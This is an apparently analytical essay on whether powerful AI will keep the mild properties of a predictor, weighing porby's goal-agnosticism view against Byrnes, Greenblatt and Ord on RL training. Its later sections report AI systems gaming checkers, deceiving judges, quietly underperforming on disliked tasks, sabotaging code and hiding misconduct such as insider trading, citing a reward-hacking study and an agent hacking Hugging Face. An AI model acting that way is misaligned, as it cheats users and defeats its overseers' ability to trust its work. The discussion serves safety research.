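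For a system acting in the open world, many more things affect value, including the people who assign the reward, the computers that record it, and anyone who might turn the system off. A model that learned only what mattered for reward would therefore tend to learn about all of them. Its developers could accurately describe its scope as "anything that increases reward", but this description would not rule out the behavior they were worried about. In the *FAQ*, porby likewise warns that optimizers strong enough to exploit a complex environment will tend to do things that are hard to predict.

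Developers can sometimes narrow the scope by restricting what a system can do. A chip-design program could submit its layouts for people to test, and a proof-writing program could send its proofs to a proof checker. Founding a company is harder to restrict this way because it involves persuading people and spending money. porby's claim about scope is therefore more useful for some tasks on Byrnes's list than for others.

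Another commenter pointed out that constraints on training may not limit what people can do with the trained model. Suppose training constrains a model so tightly that the only possible solution is a perfect simulation of a computer processor. The result would surprise nobody, but the model could run any program. The commenter suggested that a future language model might similarly be able to solve hard RL problems when prompted to simulate a suitable agent. porby could answer that the simulated processor does nothing harmful until someone gives it a harmful program, which is the same distinction between default behavior and misuse that porby draws for predictors. But this means that developers need to understand the scope of both a model's training and what they ask it to do.

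The language model that porby imagined using to guide exploration could help in a different way, by making the system try familiar, humanlike strategies before strange ones. But if an unfamiliar strategy earns more reward and the system eventually finds it, further RL will strengthen that strategy, even if the system started with humanlike ones.

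## Will powerful AI keep the properties of a predictor?

porby's case for predictors would matter little if the most powerful AI systems turned out to be something else. The 70% estimate from 2023 therefore included a forecast about the industry: companies would tend toward roughly goal agnostic designs because those designs are more useful. Since then, developers have trained language models with large amounts of RL. These models still owe most of their abilities to prediction, but some of their behavior no longer looks like a predictor's.

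### Why porby expected prediction to win out

In the *FAQ*, porby acknowledges strong pressures in the other direction, since a system that optimizes hard for a goal will beat one that doesn't, and a little more agency helps with many tasks. But porby thinks people can rarely aim such an optimizer well. The stronger it is and the more complicated its environment, the more ways it will find to satisfy the stated target without doing what its user wanted. That makes it useless as well as dangerous, and users will notice the problem in weak systems long before a strong one could kill anyone. porby points out that most RL with a naive reward already learns nonsense, if it learns anything. Engineers often get useful results only by shaping the reward, or by reducing RL to a thin layer on top of a large predictive model.

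porby also expected developers to stay close to prediction because the signal that constrains a model most tightly also trains it most reliably. porby couldn't rule out a new kind of training with different dynamics, and was wary of methods that people might call predictive even though they leave a model much more freedom.

A commenter under the *FAQ* challenged the argument from uselessness with the example of a trading firm that uses AI to maximize its profits. If the system discovers insider trading and hides it well, the firm keeps the money and other investors lose it. porby replied that this was possible, but that training wouldn't easily lead to such behavior. Still, the example shows that the argument holds only when misbehavior harms the people paying for the system.

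### The warning about sparse rewards

porby did warn about one way developers might go wrong, which was heavy RL fine-tuning of a capable model with a distant, sparse reward. Nobody would know which of the many goals compatible with the reward the model had learned, and each small gain might tempt developers to push further. porby still guessed that such models would become useless before they became dangerous.

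Developers have since done something fairly close to this. In reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR), a pretrained model writes a long chain of reasoning, an automatic checker tests the answer or runs the code, and training makes the reasoning that passed more likely. In an analysis of RL for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Toby Ord credits this training with dramatic improvements in mathematics and software engineering in models like OpenAI's o1, o3 and GPT-5.

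The training clearly didn't make these models useless. It is more constrained than the training porby warned about, because developers choose problems with checkable answers and the pretrained model can already approach them in humanlike ways. But in the simplest form of this training, developers reward the model only once, after thousands of tokens, and don't grade the intermediate steps.

### The cost of avoiding RL

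Developers could try to keep a model closer to a pure predictor by using less RL. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who also answered Leong's question in 2024, argued that this could increase the danger. Without RL, a model might have to be much smarter to be equally useful, and Greenblatt thinks much of the risk is proportional to how smart a model is.

A model that solves a certain kind of problem once in 1,000 attempts is useful only to someone who can recognize the successful attempt. RL might raise the success rate enough for people to rely on the first answer. A much larger predictor might also do so, but its owners would then have to keep a much more capable model safe. Greenblatt suspected that the careful conditioning proposed by Hubinger and colleagues would need a dramatically smarter model, if it worked at all.

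He also pointed out that some of the risky things RL teaches are necessary for useful work. A competent agent must know something about its own abilities, for example, so any replacement for RL would have to teach that too. He therefore preferred to avoid particular kinds of RL, especially training that leads to strategies people can't understand or that often rewards a model for exploiting its feedback. He thought companies might do too little RL in which people carefully grade how a model works, because this takes a lot of skilled labor and building a bigger model is easier.

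### Why Byrnes credits imitation

Greenblatt's argument treats a model's intelligence as a large part of the danger, while Byrnes puts more weight on where the intelligence comes from. In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), he credits imitation for the mild behavior of language models, especially those released before RLVR. When the next letter in the pretraining data is "a", training directly makes the model more likely to write "a".

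Byrnes thinks brains work very differently from language models. Someone who sees a man waiting in line for ice cream learns how to get ice cream, but joins the line only if they want some or have a social drive to fit in. A language model trained on stories about people like him can write what they would do next without having any such desire. It picks up their ordinary decency the same way it picks up their skills.

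Byrnes illustrates how further training changes this mixture with three pie charts. To use invented numbers, suppose 60% of a pretrained model's behavior is nice and would stay nice, 2% is nice only until betrayal is advantageous, and 38% is incoherent or unpleasant. RLHF removes most of the last group. It can't distinguish the first two, so their ratio stays at 30 to 1, and about 97% of the model's behavior is sincerely nice. RLVR then selects whatever passes the checker. Byrnes expects this to increase the treacherous share, since ruthlessness can help a model succeed. Better checkers could reduce the damage, but he doesn't know whether they could eliminate it.

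Byrnes expects a future kind of AI that learns the way human brains do, and he thinks its safety problems will be more like MuZero's than a language model's. All of its behavior would come from RL and planning, so it would have no sincere niceness learned by imitation. Programmers would have to write a reward function that makes kindness rewarding in itself, as he thinks human social drives do, and nobody knows how to write one.

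Byrnes also responds to an objection much like porby's guess about uselessness. An imaginary critic says that if developers optimize a language model too hard against an RLHF reward, it prints "bean" over and over. Byrnes agrees, but thinks this reflects the weakness of today's RL. Humans can learn from sparse rewards in an open-ended world and then carry out a moon landing or a palace coup on the first try. An algorithm that could do the same would produce a competent agent with strange goals if its reward were badly chosen. Human brains show that such learning is possible, but we can't infer from them when developers will reproduce it.

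### Could a language model get there by imitation?

Byrnes developed this argument in *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, posted in January 2026. He wrote that imitation has safety benefits but limits capability. Language models can follow instructions sensibly, but he thinks that, unlike human societies, they can't figure out things far beyond what humans already know. One of his tests is whether an AI could found a company and grow it to $1 billion in yearly revenue without human help.

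In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, published the following month, he concluded that if language models continue to depend on imitation, they will never become superintelligent, and another kind of AI eventually will. If developers find a way to make language models superintelligent, he argued, the method will have to rely on searching for whatever actions achieve a goal, and the models will lose the protection that imitation provides. *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*, from March, describes one obstacle to reaching superintelligence through imitation. A model with fixed weights would have to imitate what a learning algorithm accomplishes by changing weights over millions of steps.

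Byrnes imagines sealing millions of language models in a virtual world for the equivalent of thousands of years. Humans in a similar position invented writing, science and industry. For the models to do the same, something would have to select which new ideas to keep, and he thinks it would have to select them by whether they achieve results. Over the centuries, this selection would weaken the influence of pretraining.

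A commenter replied that humans also pursue results without being ruthless, so a model that had imitated human goals might keep them as it learned. Greenblatt, commenting under *Foom & Doom 2*, doubted there would be a sharp division between the two kinds of AI. Developers could use a language model as one component of a system like MuZero, and he expects safety methods such as RLHF and interpretability to still apply.

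Language models have settled open problems in mathematics, including the unit distance conjecture. This is hard to reconcile with a strong version of Byrnes's claim about their limits. In comments under *LLMs are (still) mostly powered by imitative learning, not RL* (July 2026), he answered that mathematicians could quickly understand such results using ideas they already had. He had in mind something closer to the 200 years of work that led from early number theory to the Langlands program, a vast set of connections between distant areas of mathematics. He considers such leaps possible through RL, since AlphaZero surpassed centuries of human knowledge of chess and Go in 72 hours, but he hadn't seen RL do this for language models.

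This answer sets a much higher bar than solving hard problems. Porby could also still be right about much of powerful AI. If a mostly imitative model can solve problems that mathematicians couldn't, people may be able to get strongly superhuman work from it without the kind of system Byrnes fears.

### How much does RL teach?

Ord's analysis suggests that a model learns surprisingly little from RL for the amount of computing it uses. Late in pretraining, each token still provides about 3 bits of information. He checked this figure against the rough size of GPT-4. Its trillion parameters can store about 3 × 10^13 bits, and it trained on about 10^13 tokens, which also gives 3 bits per token.

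In RL with a pass-or-fail reward, the information depends on the model's chance p of passing:

information per attempt = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

This is 1 bit if the model passes half the time, and 0.08 bits if it passes 1% of the time. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, used 12,000 to 23,000 tokens per problem in a mathematics competition. One bit per 10,000 tokens is 0.0001 bits per token, and a long software task may need a million tokens. Ord estimates that RL provides 1,000 to 1,000,000 times less information than pretraining per hour of training.

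He cautions that these are upper limits and that scoring partial success could raise them. The value of the information also varies. Knowing whether a proof worked is probably worth more than knowing the exact wording of a hasty internet comment.

These figures help explain both porby's concern about sparse rewards and Byrnes's emphasis on imitation. One bit can't specify how a model should write 10,000 tokens, so almost all of a language model's method has to come from elsewhere, mostly from pretraining. Byrnes estimated that even if RLVR used half of a model's training compute, it might provide only 0.01% of the information. He suggested that it would account for a similar share of the changes to the weights, but a commenter disputed this. When a chain of reasoning passes the check, training makes every token in it more likely, much as if the model were pretraining on that text, so the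 weights can change much more than you would expect from a single bit.

### Does RL add abilities or draw them out?

Yue and colleagues tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025). They compared models before and after RLVR, counting a problem as solved if any of a given number of attempts succeeded. The RLVR versions did better when they had only a few attempts. But Byrnes reports that the original models could generally solve the problems the RLVR versions could, sometimes only after many attempts, perhaps as many as 1,000.

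A model that solves a problem in 0.1% of attempts has a 63% chance of solving it at least once in 1,000 attempts, so a problem can be within a model's abilities even if the model almost never solves it on the first try. The method may also overstate the original model's ability, since a lucky guess counts as a solution if only the final answer is checked.

Liu and colleagues (2025) at Nvidia reached a different conclusion. After longer RL training on unfamiliar tasks, their models solved problems that the original models never solved in up to 256 attempts. Byrnes, who had only skimmed the paper, suggested that the original model might already have been able to produce every step. If a solution takes 20 steps and the model gets each one right 10% of the time, it will succeed on average once in 10^20 attempts. If RL raises the rate for each step to 95%, it will succeed about 36% of the time.

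Byrnes would not call that a new ability, but the distinction does little to help porby's case. A broadly trained predictor can also produce DevilBot in principle, so porby's definition of goal agnosticism relies on dangerous behavior being extraordinarily unlikely by default. If RL can make a one-in-10^20 sequence common, it matters less that the sequence was already possible.

Byrnes cites another study, co-authored by Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, that examined the internals of models to compare RL with imitation. It found that RL mainly taught models when to use reasoning strategies they already had, such as backtracking, while imitating another reasoning model's worked solutions taught them new ones. Byrnes acknowledges that all these experiments used older, open models, so they may understate what RL does in frontier models.

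Byrnes thinks RL has not completely transformed newer models, partly because people can still read most of their reasoning. RLVR usually rewards only the result, so he would expect a completely transformed model to drift toward unreadable strings of tokens. A commenter objected that chess players and mathematicians describe their insights in familiar words even when they reached them in some other way. Byrnes agreed that readable reasoning could hide some new ways of thinking, but he did not think it could hide a complete transformation.

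More importantly for porby's thesis, RL could account for a small share of a model's abilities but a large share of its goals. Another commenter argued that pretraining might supply many facts about cities and pastries, while RL changes the few things that determine what the model tries to do. Byrnes broadly agreed, but noted that pretraining shapes goals too. A pretrained model may continue "I'm cold" with a plan to put on a coat, and once it can use tools, it can act on such plans.

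### Unwanted behavior after RL

*Four LLM loss functions → four flavors of LLM misalignment* (Byrnes, August 2026) matches common kinds of misbehavior to types of training. Imitation reproduces human vices, such as Sydney's jealousy, and training on human approval encourages flattery. When another language model judges the work, a model learns to trick the judge. Training with automatic checkers produces what Byrnes calls a "literal genie", which does whatever satisfies the check. He blames these checkers for recent cases of AI agents cheating illegally, including one in which an OpenAI system hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. The classification is plausible, but Byrnes based it on other people's reports, and we can't separate the effects of different kinds of training from these incidents alone.

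In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), Anthropic studied the effect of learning to cheat more directly. Researchers gave a pretrained model information about ways to cheat on coding tasks, then trained it with RL in some of the company's real coding environments. The model learned to cheat and also began to cooperate with malicious users, reason about harmful goals and sabotage code, none of which the training had directly rewarded. Safety training on ordinary conversations made it behave well in conversations, but it still misbehaved as an agent. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable, it still cheated, but the wider misbehavior largely disappeared.

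That last result fits the inference account of emergent misalignment, in which a model treats its training as evidence about the character it is playing. It supports porby's view that fine-tuning can work like conditioning, but here ordinary coding tasks conditioned the model into a harmful character. The study doesn't show that RL gave the model one stable goal, because its behavior varied with the setting and with how the researchers described the cheating. The study also doesn't measure how often this would happen by itself, because the researchers taught the model the cheats beforehand.

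A model could also have preferences about the purpose of its work. For example, it might have ethical doubts about a task and quietly put less effort into it instead of refusing. A person with similar doubts might do the same, so even a model trained with a lot of RL could have learned this behavior from human text. The behavior would be a problem for users even if the model had no goal that persisted across tasks.

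porby's definition would still allow a model to have many preferences of this kind, as long as each depended on its input. In the *FAQ*, porby suspected that RLHF had already weakened this dependence slightly, by building in the helpful assistant's values so that no prompt had to call them up. Jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safety training, suggested to porby that those values weren't truly unconditional. Byrnes likewise expects models trained with several kinds of reward to misbehave differently depending on which kind of test they seem to be facing. But a model that cheats only when it recognizes a certain kind of task can still do a lot of damage if people give it that task every day.

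Byrnes worries about developers' plans to use much more RL, because a comparatively small contribution from it has already caused obvious problems. Anthropic's experiment suggests that the amount of RL isn't the only thing that matters, since one change to the instructions prevented most of the wider harm without stopping the cheating.
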